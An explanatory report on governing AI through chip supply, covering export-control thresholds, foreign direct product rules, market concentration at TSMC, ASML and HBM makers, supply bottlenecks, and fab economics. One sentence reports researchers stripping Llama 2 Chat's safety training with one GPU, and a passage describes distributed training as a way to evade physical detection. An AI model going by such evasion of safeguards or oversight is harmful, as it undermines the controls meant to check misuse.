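# Chip supply and the regulation of AI computing: what concentrated manufacturing makes possible and where it fails

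## How can the supply of chips be used to regulate AI?

Training and running an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a handful of companies make. A government can therefore influence who develops AI, and how fast, by regulating the supply of those chips. Researchers call this approach compute governance, where "compute" means the computing power available for AI, measured by the number of chips weighted by their performance. The United States has taken this approach furthest. Since October 2022, it has restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them.

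The relevant processors are AI accelerators, or AI chips, whose circuits suit the arithmetic of AI models. That arithmetic is mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and the Chinese company Huawei sells the Ascend line.

### From a design file to a data centre

Much of the policy literature still uses Nvidia's H100 as the reference chip, although it went on sale in 2022 and is no longer the newest accelerator. Its route to a data centre is typical.

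Nvidia, in California, designs the H100 but has no factory that could make it. Its engineers lay out the chip's 80 billion transistors with design software, most of which comes from two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, and from Siemens of Germany. Nvidia then sends the design, a very large file, to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other firms.

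TSMC builds up circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across, in a factory called a fab. Lithography machines print the pattern of each layer with light. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print the rest. After some months, TSMC cuts the wafer into dies, the individual chips. An H100 die covers about 814 square millimetres, so a wafer has room for only about sixty, and some of those will not work. The share of dies that work is called the yield. TSMC makes the H100 on a version of its 5-nanometre process node. The number labels a generation of technology and no longer corresponds to any measured length on the chip, though smaller numbers still mean denser transistors.

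The processor die can do arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) narrows that gap by stacking memory chips right beside the processor. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging then joins the processor die and the HBM stacks on a shared slice of silicon with very fine wiring. TSMC does this step too, under the name CoWoS.

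Contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's Foxconn and Quanta mount the finished accelerators in servers, commonly eight per server. The largest buyers outside China are the cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which install thousands of servers in data centres and rent them out. Most AI developers do not own the chips they train on.

### Why compute is easier to govern than other inputs

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the standard case for regulating AI through computing power, or compute, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by nineteen researchers at universities, policy institutes and the AI company OpenAI. They report that the compute used to train notable AI systems had doubled roughly every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, and that using more of it had fairly reliably produced better models. Data,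 algorithms and skilled people matter as well, but the researchers argue that compute is different because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from a very concentrated supply chain.

Large clusters of AI chips can be detected because of their size. When Sastry and colleagues published their paper, Amazon's cloud division had announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s. An eight-chip server draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so the 2,500 servers in that cluster would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage or networking. That is as much as tens of thousands of American households use, and it requires permits, a grid connection and a building that satellites can photograph. Sastry and colleagues note that an owner might still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Most large data centres also hold general-purpose machines, so an observer who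 finds the building cannot tell from that alone whether anyone is training AI in it.

Chips are excludable, meaning that one party can keep another from using them. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it or refuse a customer, and capacity that one developer is using is unavailable to anyone else. Algorithms are harder to restrict. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed, because anyone with a copy of a published idea can easily make another. The same is true of a trained model once its developer has posted it online.

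Concentrated manufacturing makes it easier for a government to track chips and to deny them to particular buyers. Suppose fifty foundries in twenty countries could make something equivalent to an H100. A government would need sales records from all fifty to know where the chips had gone, and a buyer refused by one foundry could go to another. With only one foundry, the records are in one place and a refusal is hard to get around. Supply is also inelastic, meaning that high prices do not quickly bring in new producers, because EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A government can therefore count chips at the source and exclude a buyer by persuading or compelling very few sellers. This advantage is greatest at the factory and shrinks as chips pass through distributors and resellers to thousands of owners.

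Regulating only high-end data-centre AI chips should also, in principle, limit side effects, because the rules need not affect phones, cars or home computers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that these chips made up less than 1 per cent of all advanced chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

### Putting a number on a chip

Compute is easier to quantify than talent. Citation counts are a poor measure of a scientist's ability, but an outsider can use a chip's specification to work out roughly what a cluster can do. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If developers achieve 30 per cent of that peak in practice, 20,000 H100s need about 39 days to carry out 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the estimate of GPT-4's training compute that Sastry and colleagues use.

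US export rules rest on a measure of this type, total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export controls, sets out the formula in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, so the formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2, and the result usually equals the "operations per second" figure on a datasheet. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on.

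One trap is that datasheets often give two speeds. The dense figure is what the hardware does when it performs every multiplication. The sparse figure assumes a model in which many values are zero, so that the chip can skip them. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) describes the dense figure as the true performance of the hardware and notes that sparse methods tend to cost some accuracy. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100 with sparsity, and half that without. TPP uses the dense figure:

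989 × 16 = 15,824, or roughly 15,800

Because TPP is multiplied by bit length, a designer can't change a chip's rating by choosing a different number format. The H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the 8-bit calculation (1,979 × 8) gives almost the same TPP as the 16-bit one.

A data-centre chip falls into the most tightly controlled category at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres, counting only dies made on advanced process nodes. The H100's is about 19. Performance density catches small chips that individually fall below the TPP limit but that a buyer could combine in large numbers. Neither measure includes memory bandwidth or the speed of the links between chips, both of which Sastry and colleagues list among the specifications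 that determine a chip's quality. Two accelerators with equal TPP can therefore differ a good deal in usefulness.

Applicants for a licence to export AI chips must add up the total processing performance (TPP) of the chips in a shipment and state the sum for each item, according to the regulation's text as reproduced by CustomsMobile. For a thousand H100s, the sum would be about 15.8 million.

### Seeing, allocating, enforcing

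Governments can do three fairly different things with this lever, and the differences matter because success at one implies little about the others.

Governments can use the chip supply to see who has compute. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations and any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. The order did not forbid anything, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says the order showed that governments can administer such reporting, but points out that nobody had tested the accuracy of the reports against a company determined to mislead.

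Governments can also decide who gets compute, using export controls to deny it to some users and subsidies to provide it to others. As an example of a subsidy, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives the US National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that offers researchers access to publicly owned machines. More ambitiously, one or more governments could buy a large reserve of chips and release or withhold capacity to adjust the pace of AI progress, though none has tried this.

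Finally, they can enforce rules about what people do with compute. For example, a cloud company could cut off a customer who breaks a safety requirement. More speculative proposals would build limits into the chip, so that it could not connect to more than a set number of other chips or would stop working when its licence expired.

Concentrated manufacturing helps most with allocation, because a sale is a single event that a supplier can refuse. Monitoring and enforcement both require some control over the chip for years after it leaves the factory. Ansari similarly criticizes existing export controls for assuming that someone can check what a buyer does with a chip, notice when it moves on through a third country and stop a barred user from renting it over a network, when the controls provide no way to do any of these things.

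### Export licences, and the reach of US law

An export licence is a government's permission to send an item to a particular recipient abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods with technical thresholds such as the TPP limit. A seller whose product meets a threshold checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use, and must apply for a licence if the rules require one. The effect of the controls depends mostly on how BIS treats these applications. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for advanced chips going to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and a presumption of approval for other destinations where the rule required a licence. The presumption of approval did not extend to firms whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in an embargoed country. BIS has since revised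 its licensing policy.

The foreign direct product rule can extend US export controls to goods that never enter the United States, such as a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Shanghai. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad can be covered if it is the "direct product" of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where a major component is itself such a product. The item's destination or recipient must also fall within the rule. The version for national security goods, for example, requires both a "product scope" and a "country scope". If an item meets these conditions, the seller must work out whether the transaction needs a licence, as an exporter in the United States would.

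TSMC's advanced fabs easily meet the plant test. They contain deposition, etching and inspection machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and the chips inside them were designed with American software. No other supplier could replace all of this at the leading edge. This dependence explains the legal claim and much of the reason TSMC complies. A fab that lost American spare parts, software and service engineers would struggle to keep running, and TSMC's biggest customers are also American.

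### Doubts about the lever

Sastry and colleagues describe most of their policy mechanisms as illustrations, and they disagree among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable. In a summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues add that several co-authors work at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how governments regulate AI, and say that suspicion for this reason is healthy.

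Their main technical worry is efficiency. Each year, better algorithms reduce the compute developers need to reach a given level of ability, and better chips make that compute cheaper. A rule meant to keep a fixed capability away from someone therefore loses force every year, but a rule about who can build the most capable models should last longer. As long as more compute continues to produce more capable models, the leaders will still need enormous clusters.

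Some dangerous systems may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, around a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 required. Researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a model anyone could download. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that controls on large clusters do not cover work on this scale.

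Developers may also split one training run across many small sites, which would leave no single large building to find. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, and it is unclear whether the method can catch up. If it keeps scaling, he thinks frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade.

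A working system could also do harm. Reports on who computes what may expose trade secrets or private activity, and a dominant company or an authoritarian government would have reason to capture a body that can grant or deny compute. Sastry and colleagues would limit controls to industrial-scale computing and to risks too large for anyone to compensate for afterwards, with judicial review and a yearly check of the thresholds.

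The supply chain could also become less concentrated. Restricting chip sales encourages this, because a country that cannot buy advanced chips has a stronger motive to build a supply chain without American involvement. Sastry and colleagues think this would be incredibly challenging but possible over time. Ansari, writing two years later, treats all hardware-level governance as depending on whether it happens, and notes that China is investing with this aim.

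## How concentrated is AI chip production, and which step limits output?

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Squaring makes large firms count disproportionately. One firm with 90 per cent of a market contributes 8,100, and the remaining 10 per cent adds at most 100, if one rival holds all of it. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. US competition agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, equivalent to between five and six equal firms.

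Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint from the State University of New York, scored much of the AI supply chain this way, as of July 2026:

| Step | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip design software | top three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
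| Cloud computing | top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of AI models | top firm, 19% | about 1,150 |

The steps that produce the chips are well above the 1,800 mark, but competition authorities have mostly looked at model developers and cloud companies, whose markets are both below it.

These scores are only as reliable as the market estimates Akimitsu compiled from other sources. The packaging score is 90 squared, based on an analyst firm's round figure of 90% for TSMC's market share. The model score uses traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. It leaves out people who use chatbots directly, and the real market may be much more concentrated. Some of the data is also old. The sources for ASML's monopoly date from 2021 and 2022, which hardly matters because ASML still has no competitor, but market shares elsewhere in the supply chain can change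 within months.

The quarterly HBM revenue shares in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* give exactly Akimitsu's concentration score for the end of 2025, when SK Hynix had 57 per cent, Samsung 22 and Micron 21. By the second quarter of 2026, Samsung had risen to 33 per cent and SK Hynix had fallen to 50, which lowers the index to about 3,900. The market is still as concentrated as one with only two and a half firms of equal size.

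### Which share of the market does TSMC have?

The table has no row for manufacturing the processor dies, because Akimitsu gives no firm-level index for that step. Published figures for TSMC's share range from 38 per cent to more than 90 per cent, depending on what the analyst counts.

TSMC earned 73 per cent of "pure-play" foundry revenue in both the first and second quarters of 2026, according to the market-research firm Counterpoint Research. Pure-play foundries design no chips of their own, although Counterpoint also includes Samsung's foundry arm. Samsung had about 7 per cent and China's SMIC about 5 per cent. The first-quarter shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of squared market shares) of roughly 5,400. These figures cover every process node, including old ones that supply cars and washing machines.

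TSMC's 38 per cent share is based on Counterpoint's wider definition of the market, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*. This definition also includes firms that only package and test chips, and companies such as Texas Instruments that manufacture their own designs. It puts the 2025 market at $320 billion, and TSMC's share then adds only 1,444 points to the index. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) counts only foundry sales and forecasts $253.3 billion for 2026, less than Counterpoint's total for 2025.

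The relevant market for AI accelerators is much narrower, covering only wafers made at 5 nanometres and below. The research institute Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced-node fabrication at about 90 per cent. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the 90 per cent that analysts usually cite may include 7-nanometre capacity, so its model also uses 85 and 95 per cent. Even a share of 85 per cent gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 7,200.

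TSMC's rivals at the leading edge, Intel and Samsung, do not produce in high volume at a good yield. Both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights. But Samsung's 3-nanometre yields were between 30 and 40 per cent for much of 2025, Tom's Hardware reports, and Intel does not expect its newest process to reach normal industry yields until 2027. A customer placing a very large order for accelerators in 2026 therefore has little choice but to use TSMC.

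### Counting countries instead of firms

A regulator needs to know how many companies would have to comply with a rule and how many governments would have to agree to it, and these numbers can be very different. The two South Korean HBM makers together had more than 80 per cent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so the HBM index rises from 3,900 by company to above 7,000 by country of headquarters. Akimitsu finds a wider gap for frontier model developers, where the index is around 500 by developer and above 5,000 by country, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese.

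This also affects how to read Akimitsu's highest scores. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, scores 9,804 because China produces about 99 per cent of the primary supply. That score measures concentration by country, regardless of how many Chinese companies produce the metal, so it is not comparable with the 8,100 for packaging.

The most commonly cited figure is that Taiwan makes 92 per cent of leading-edge logic chips. Akimitsu repeats it, but it comes from a 2021 study that predates TSMC's production in Arizona, and the share in late 2026 is probably somewhat lower. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC produced about 976,000 wafers on its 3- and 5-nanometre nodes in the last quarter of 2025, out of about 1,085,000 worldwide. Even if Arizona made 30,000 of TSMC's wafers each month, which is probably too many, Taiwan would still have made about 82 per cent of the world total. A reasonable but rough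 estimate of Taiwan's share is therefore between 80 and 90 per cent.

Production at the newest nodes is especially concentrated in Taiwan. TSMC makes nearly all its 2-nanometre chips there, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, and its main 3-nanometre site is a complex in southern Taiwan, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). TSMC aims to start volume production of 3-nanometre chips in Arizona in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). But TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia, so it still has to fly dies from Arizona to Taiwan to package them into accelerators.

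### What the largest chip designers used in 2025

A step with few suppliers may still have spare capacity, so concentration alone doesn't show which step limits output. To identify the limiting step, Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's advanced logic, CoWoS packaging and HBM went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI accelerators.

Epoch multiplied the number of accelerators each company shipped by the die area, memory and packaging wafer space each model uses, allowed for dies and packages that fail, and divided by total world supply. Because a logic die leaves the fab roughly 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, while packaging and HBM enter about 8 weeks before, Epoch compared the chips of 2025 with logic supply from about September 2024 to August 2025 and with HBM supply from about November 2024 to November 2025.

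Most of these inputs, including the lags, are uncertain, so Epoch gave each one a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing a random value from every range and calculating the shares. It used the median result as its estimate. Epoch estimates that the four designers used over 90 per cent of CoWoS capacity and over 90 per cent of HBM by value, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic dies. Phones, PCs and other products used the rest of these dies.

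If the four had wanted to make twice as many accelerators of the same design, their share of logic would have risen from 12 to 24 per cent. They could probably have got the extra wafers by paying more, leaving other customers with about a seventh fewer. But they already used 90 per cent of packaging and HBM, so doubling would have required 180 per cent of the industry's output. Outbidding every other customer would have freed at most another 10 per cent, so almost all the increase would have needed new production lines. If other customers had kept what they had, supply would have had to nearly double.

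These four companies' high share of HBM and CoWoS packaging does not prove there is a shortage. Hardly anyone outside AI buys either, so the four would take most of the supply even in a glut. Stronger evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which describes all three HBM makers as effectively sold out. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even for the EUV machines inside them.

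The same analysis, published in May 2026, breaks the period into quarters and uses a shorter lag of about ten weeks for logic. Packaging was the tightest step from late 2024 to early 2025. TSMC then expanded packaging capacity, and the four designers' share of CoWoS fell to between 80 and 85 per cent. HBM became the main limit during 2025 because new accelerators carried much more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, against 141 on the older H200. The designers' share of logic stayed at about 11 per cent throughout.

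These figures are all estimates. Epoch infers the number of chips from revenue and estimated prices, and it relies on analysts for packaging capacity because TSMC does not publish it. Epoch assumes TSMC could package 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, whereas Tom's Hardware gives roughly 80,000, which would make the designers' share smaller. Still, errors of that size could not explain the difference between 12 per cent and 80 or 90 per cent.

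### Have logic wafers become the limit in 2026?

The 12 per cent figure combines all wafers from 3 to 5 nanometres. That was reasonable in 2025, when most accelerators used the 5-nanometre family. But in 2026, Nvidia, Google and Amazon have all been moving their new accelerators to 3 nanometres, where phone and PC companies were already using most of the capacity.

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, concluded in March that 3-nanometre wafers had become one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest. In its model, AI takes just under 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. These figures include networking chips and the ordinary processors that sit beside accelerators, so they are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Repeating the doubling exercise with the 2026 share gives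 a very different answer, because twice as much AI hardware would need almost 120 per cent of the supply, and higher bids could not produce the missing wafers. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to fall short of demand for two years, because it has to build cleanrooms before it can install more machines.

TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reported that 3-nanometre wafers and advanced packaging were both in short supply in April. It added that companies finalise most chip designs one to three years ahead, so it is hard to switch foundries in the meantime. In June, TSMC was making 160,000 to 175,000 3-nanometre wafers a month and still couldn't fill its orders, and TechNode reported that TSMC planned to raise prices by up to 15 per cent. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters that month, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (quoted in Wang,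 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

Packaging now limits output less than it did. Doubling the four designers' 2025 output would take roughly 1.1 million CoWoS wafers a year. Epoch AI's model uses forecasts that TSMC's capacity will reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, or about 1.1 to 1.3 million a year, which is about enough. But new accelerators use more packaging area per chip, and TrendForce expected the shortage to ease only slightly by 2027.

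There is also a reasonable case that HBM is the tighter limit. In May, Epoch AI expected the memory bottleneck to last through 2027 and described advanced logic as a problem that would grow over the next few years. TechSoda's newsletter *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* argues that the limit moved from packaging to HBM in the first half of 2026. Chiam and colleagues partly agree. They estimate that diverting a quarter of the phone industry's 3-nanometre wafers would allow Nvidia to make about 700,000 more of its new Rubin accelerators, but only if it could also get the memory and packaging.

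On balance, the supply of 3-nanometre wafers now limits output as much as the supply of HBM does, and may limit it more. The main limit probably differs between companies. According to TrendForce, Nvidia reserved wafers, packaging and memory early, while Google was late to secure some components, which slowed the growth of its products.

The limit may even lie further upstream. At a ceremony in Arizona on 4 December 2026, Wei told customers that he had no more wafers to share. According to UDN's *台積電董座魏哲家：沒有多餘晶圓了*, he blamed ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research for delivering too few machines and told customers to pester them instead. He was joking, and a supplier with a waiting list has an obvious reason to blame others. But UDN adds that the toolmakers are themselves short of memory and power-management chips, partly because AI customers have reserved the supply for years ahead.

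### Where should a regulator act?

Which step a regulator should target depends on whether it wants to keep chips from a particular buyer or change how many exist. An accelerator needs a logic die, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging, so withholding any one of them stops a buyer who has no other source, even if that step has spare capacity. To block a particular buyer, a regulator should look for a step with few suppliers and poor substitutes, and the concentration index is a fair first guide.

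To change the total number of accelerators produced, however, a regulator would have to act on the step that limits output. If that step is HBM, neither a subsidy for more packaging lines nor a modest cut in packaging would change the total. The limiting step moved from packaging to HBM and then at least partly to 3-nanometre logic in about two years, so a rule that takes that long to draft could easily target the wrong one.

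The index also doesn't measure how easily a buyer can find an alternative. Packaging scores 8,100, but the packaging companies ASE and Amkor already take work that TSMC cannot handle, and Intel sells a competing method. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia went to Amkor to package H200s for China. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC keeps the most demanding stages in-house, so these alternatives are incomplete. Even so, a refusal by TSMC's packaging division would be easier to get around than one by ASML.

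Restrictions also take effect at different speeds. Accelerator shipments would fall about eight weeks after a supplier stopped delivering HBM, and ten to sixteen weeks after one stopped delivering logic dies, based on Epoch's lags and ignoring stockpiles. A ban on selling EUV machines would leave existing fabs running and would mainly affect chips that a new fab might have made years later.

Capping a product has the smallest side effects when nearly all of it goes into AI. By this measure, HBM and packaging are better targets than logic, because a cap on advanced wafers in 2025 would have fallen mostly on phones and computers. The difference is shrinking at 3 nanometres, if the forecast that AI's share will be 86 per cent in 2027 is right.

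A shortage of a component also has different effects from a rise in its price. Akimitsu uses a standard result that a small percentage change in an input's price changes the product's cost by that percentage multiplied by the input's share of the cost. Gallium is such a tiny part of a chip's cost that even a steep price rise would barely change the total, but losing the supply altogether could stop production. HBM is unusual in being both essential and expensive. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 it made up about two-thirds of the four designers' spending on components, so a 10 per cent rise in its price would add nearly 7 per cent to that spending.

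Suppliers also lose less by obeying export controls when their order books are full. Samsung sent Chinese customers an estimated 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, in December 2024 alone. New US controls then closed that market, and by the second half of 2025 the four American designers were buying nearly all the HBM in the world, according to Epoch AI. The makers had no trouble selling their memory to other buyers. In a glut, losing Chinese customers would leave production lines idle, and the companies would have much more reason to lobby against the controls.

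## Why do so few firms and places make advanced chips?

In the early 2000s, by a common industry count, about two dozen companies could manufacture chips at the leading edge, which was then the 130-nanometre node. By 2019 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel remained. The number fell because each node cost more than the one before, so a manufacturer needed more orders to pay for it. The manufacturers with the most orders also learned fastest how to make chips that worked.

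### A half-empty fab loses money

TSMC's new 1.4-nanometre site in Taichung, Taiwan, will reportedly cost $48.5 billion (TweakTown, *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab*). That sum probably covers several buildings. TSMC plans to spend between $60 billion and $64 billion on buildings and equipment across all its sites in 2026, a budget it confirmed in October (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*). Between 2005 and 2009 it spent an average of $2.4 billion a year (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, *Apple-TSMC*, 2026).

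The owner pays for a fab before selling any wafers from it. Suppose the fab costs $20 billion, can process 20,000 wafers a month and has five years to pay for itself before its best customers move to newer nodes. If it runs full, each wafer has to bring in about $16,700 to cover the building and machines. If it runs half full, that doubles to about $33,300. Kundojjala and colleagues use $18,000 as the price of a wafer on 18A-P, a version of Intel's newest process. At that price, a half-full fab would lose money on every wafer under these assumptions, even if labour and materials were free.

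Developing the manufacturing process is another fixed cost. TSMC's research budget rose from $1 billion in 2010 to more than $8 billion in 2025, and it would have been about the same if the company had sold half as many wafers. Its capital spending in 2025 was about $41 billion, a third of its revenue. A foundry with a tenth of TSMC's revenue would have had to spend more than three times its own revenue to match that.

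### Pooling other companies' orders

Before 1987, a company that designed chips generally had to own a factory or rent spare capacity from a competitor, which could see the designs and would put its own products first. Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 to manufacture only for other companies. Designers no longer needed their own factory, and TSMC could fill one factory with orders from many designers.

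By 2025 TSMC was making 12,682 products for 534 customers, according to company figures quoted on the industry forum SemiWiki. If one customer's product flops, another's orders can use the machines. The fabs can also stay busy when demand shifts from one industry to another. Smartphones brought in nearly half of TSMC's revenue in early 2020 and 29 per cent by late 2025, while high-performance computing, the category that includes AI, grew to 58 per cent. A company that makes only its own chips, as Intel mostly does, can't make up for weak sales with other companies' orders.

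A new node still needs at least one customer big enough to fill it from the start. For TSMC, that customer was Apple, which had first approached Intel. Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, turned Apple down because he thought the volume would not justify the low margin. In 2013, TSMC committed $10 billion to capacity for Apple's phone chips. Apple's annual spending at TSMC grew from $2 billion in 2014 to $24 billion in 2025, and Apple has usually bought more than half of each new node's early output.

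Kundojjala and colleagues think TSMC would probably not have become nearly so dominant without that business. This can't be tested, but the early years do look precarious. Samsung won more than 60 per cent of Apple's next big order in 2015, after TSMC had built the capacity. The economics explain why there is room for only a few firms at the leading edge, but not why TSMC is the largest of them. Its lead owes a good deal to Intel's refusal and to TSMC's willingness to take on debt for one customer.

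### Yield, and why it improves with volume

Even a full fab earns little if most of its dies fail. A speck of dust or a slight misprint can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall on the wafer at random, the average number per die is the die's area multiplied by the defect density, which is the number of defects per square centimetre. The probability that a die has no defects is then:

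yield = e^(−area × defect density)

The H100's die covers 8.14 square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the average die has 0.81 defects and about 44 per cent of dies have none. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the average die has 2.4 and only about 9 per cent have none.

A wafer holds about 63 whole dies. The better fab gets about 28 good ones from each wafer, and the worse fab gets 5 or 6. If each spends $18,000 on a wafer, a good die costs the better fab about $650 and the worse fab about $3,300.

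Defects reduce yield much less when dies are small. For a phone chip of one square centimetre, the same two defect densities give yields of 90 and 74 per cent. A foundry with a mediocre process can therefore sell phone chips but cannot compete in making large accelerators.

Real yields are usually higher than this formula predicts, partly because defects tend to cluster, so several land on the same die. Makers also save many flawed dies by switching off the faulty parts. The H100's die has 144 identical processing blocks, and Nvidia sells its main version with 132 of them switched on, so a die with a few faulty blocks can still be sold as an H100.

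The formula also gives a sense of how far Intel is behind TSMC. Kundojjala and colleagues put the yield of a 150-square-millimetre die above 80 per cent on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and suggest that Intel's 18A family could reach 70 per cent or more for dies of about that size. Those yields imply roughly 0.15 and 0.24 defects per square centimetre. At those defect rates, a die as large as the H100's would have yields of 30 per cent and 14 per cent before any defective dies are salvaged. These results are very rough because both starting yields are lower bounds, but they suggest that a modest difference in yield for a laptop chip could double the cost of an accelerator.

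Defect density falls with practice. A wafer goes through many hundreds of steps, and engineers find the faulty steps by comparing failed dies with the records of the machines that processed them. More wafers give them more evidence and more chances to try a fix. Phone chips suit this work because they are small enough that a tolerable share work even early on, and Apple orders them in enormous numbers. Kundojjala and colleagues argue that Apple in effect paid for TSMC's learning on every major node since 20 nanometres. Nvidia's accelerators have mostly been a node or two behind Apple's chips, using processes that were already mature.

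Samsung has had the opposite experience. Its low 3-nanometre yields put off large outside customers, which left it with fewer wafers to learn from. According to Tom's Hardware, Samsung could not use its own 3-nanometre processor in the Galaxy S25 phone and bought Qualcomm chips made by TSMC instead. Samsung is one of the world's largest phone makers, so access to volume isn't enough to ensure good yields. Customers also hesitate to help a struggling foundry catch up. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that leaving TSMC would cost Apple $2 billion to $5 billion in redesign and testing and leave it with inferior products for two or three years.

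### How GlobalFoundries left the leading edge

AMD, the American processor company, spun off its fabs in 2009 to create GlobalFoundries, backed by an Abu Dhabi state investment fund. GlobalFoundries took over IBM's chip business in 2015, including many of its researchers. By 2018 it was preparing to make 7-nanometre chips in Malta, New York, and had installed EUV machines there.

In August 2018 GlobalFoundries halted its 7-nanometre programme indefinitely, and AMD moved its newest processors to TSMC. GlobalFoundries had a rich owner and might well have got the technology working, but it didn't have enough customers. Its revenue was about $6 billion a year against TSMC's $34 billion. A competitive 7-nanometre line would have cost billions more, and few companies besides AMD were likely to order enough chips to fill it. TSMC was already making 7-nanometre chips in volume for Apple.

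UMC, Taiwan's second-largest foundry, stopped trying to develop the most advanced nodes at about the same time. Both companies have since earned a steady income from older nodes, making chips for cars, radios and displays. Returning would be very hard, because engineers develop each node from what they learned on the previous one.

### Three decades of work on EUV

Extreme ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the most advanced DUV machines, so it can print finer patterns. It is also hard to work with. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by hitting about 50,000 falling droplets of molten tin every second and turning them into plasma.

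Researchers in Japan and the United States began work on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in the 1980s. In the late 1990s, a group of companies led by Intel paid American national laboratories to develop it, and ASML joined the effort. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in volume production until about 2018 or 2019. For years, the main obstacle was that the light source was too weak to expose enough wafers per hour.

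Intel, TSMC and Samsung helped ASML pay for all this. In 2012 they agreed to buy shares in the company and to contribute about €1.4 billion to its research. The following year ASML bought Cymer, the Californian company that made its light sources. Zeiss in Germany makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, also German, makes the lasers. Both spent years developing parts that only ASML buys.

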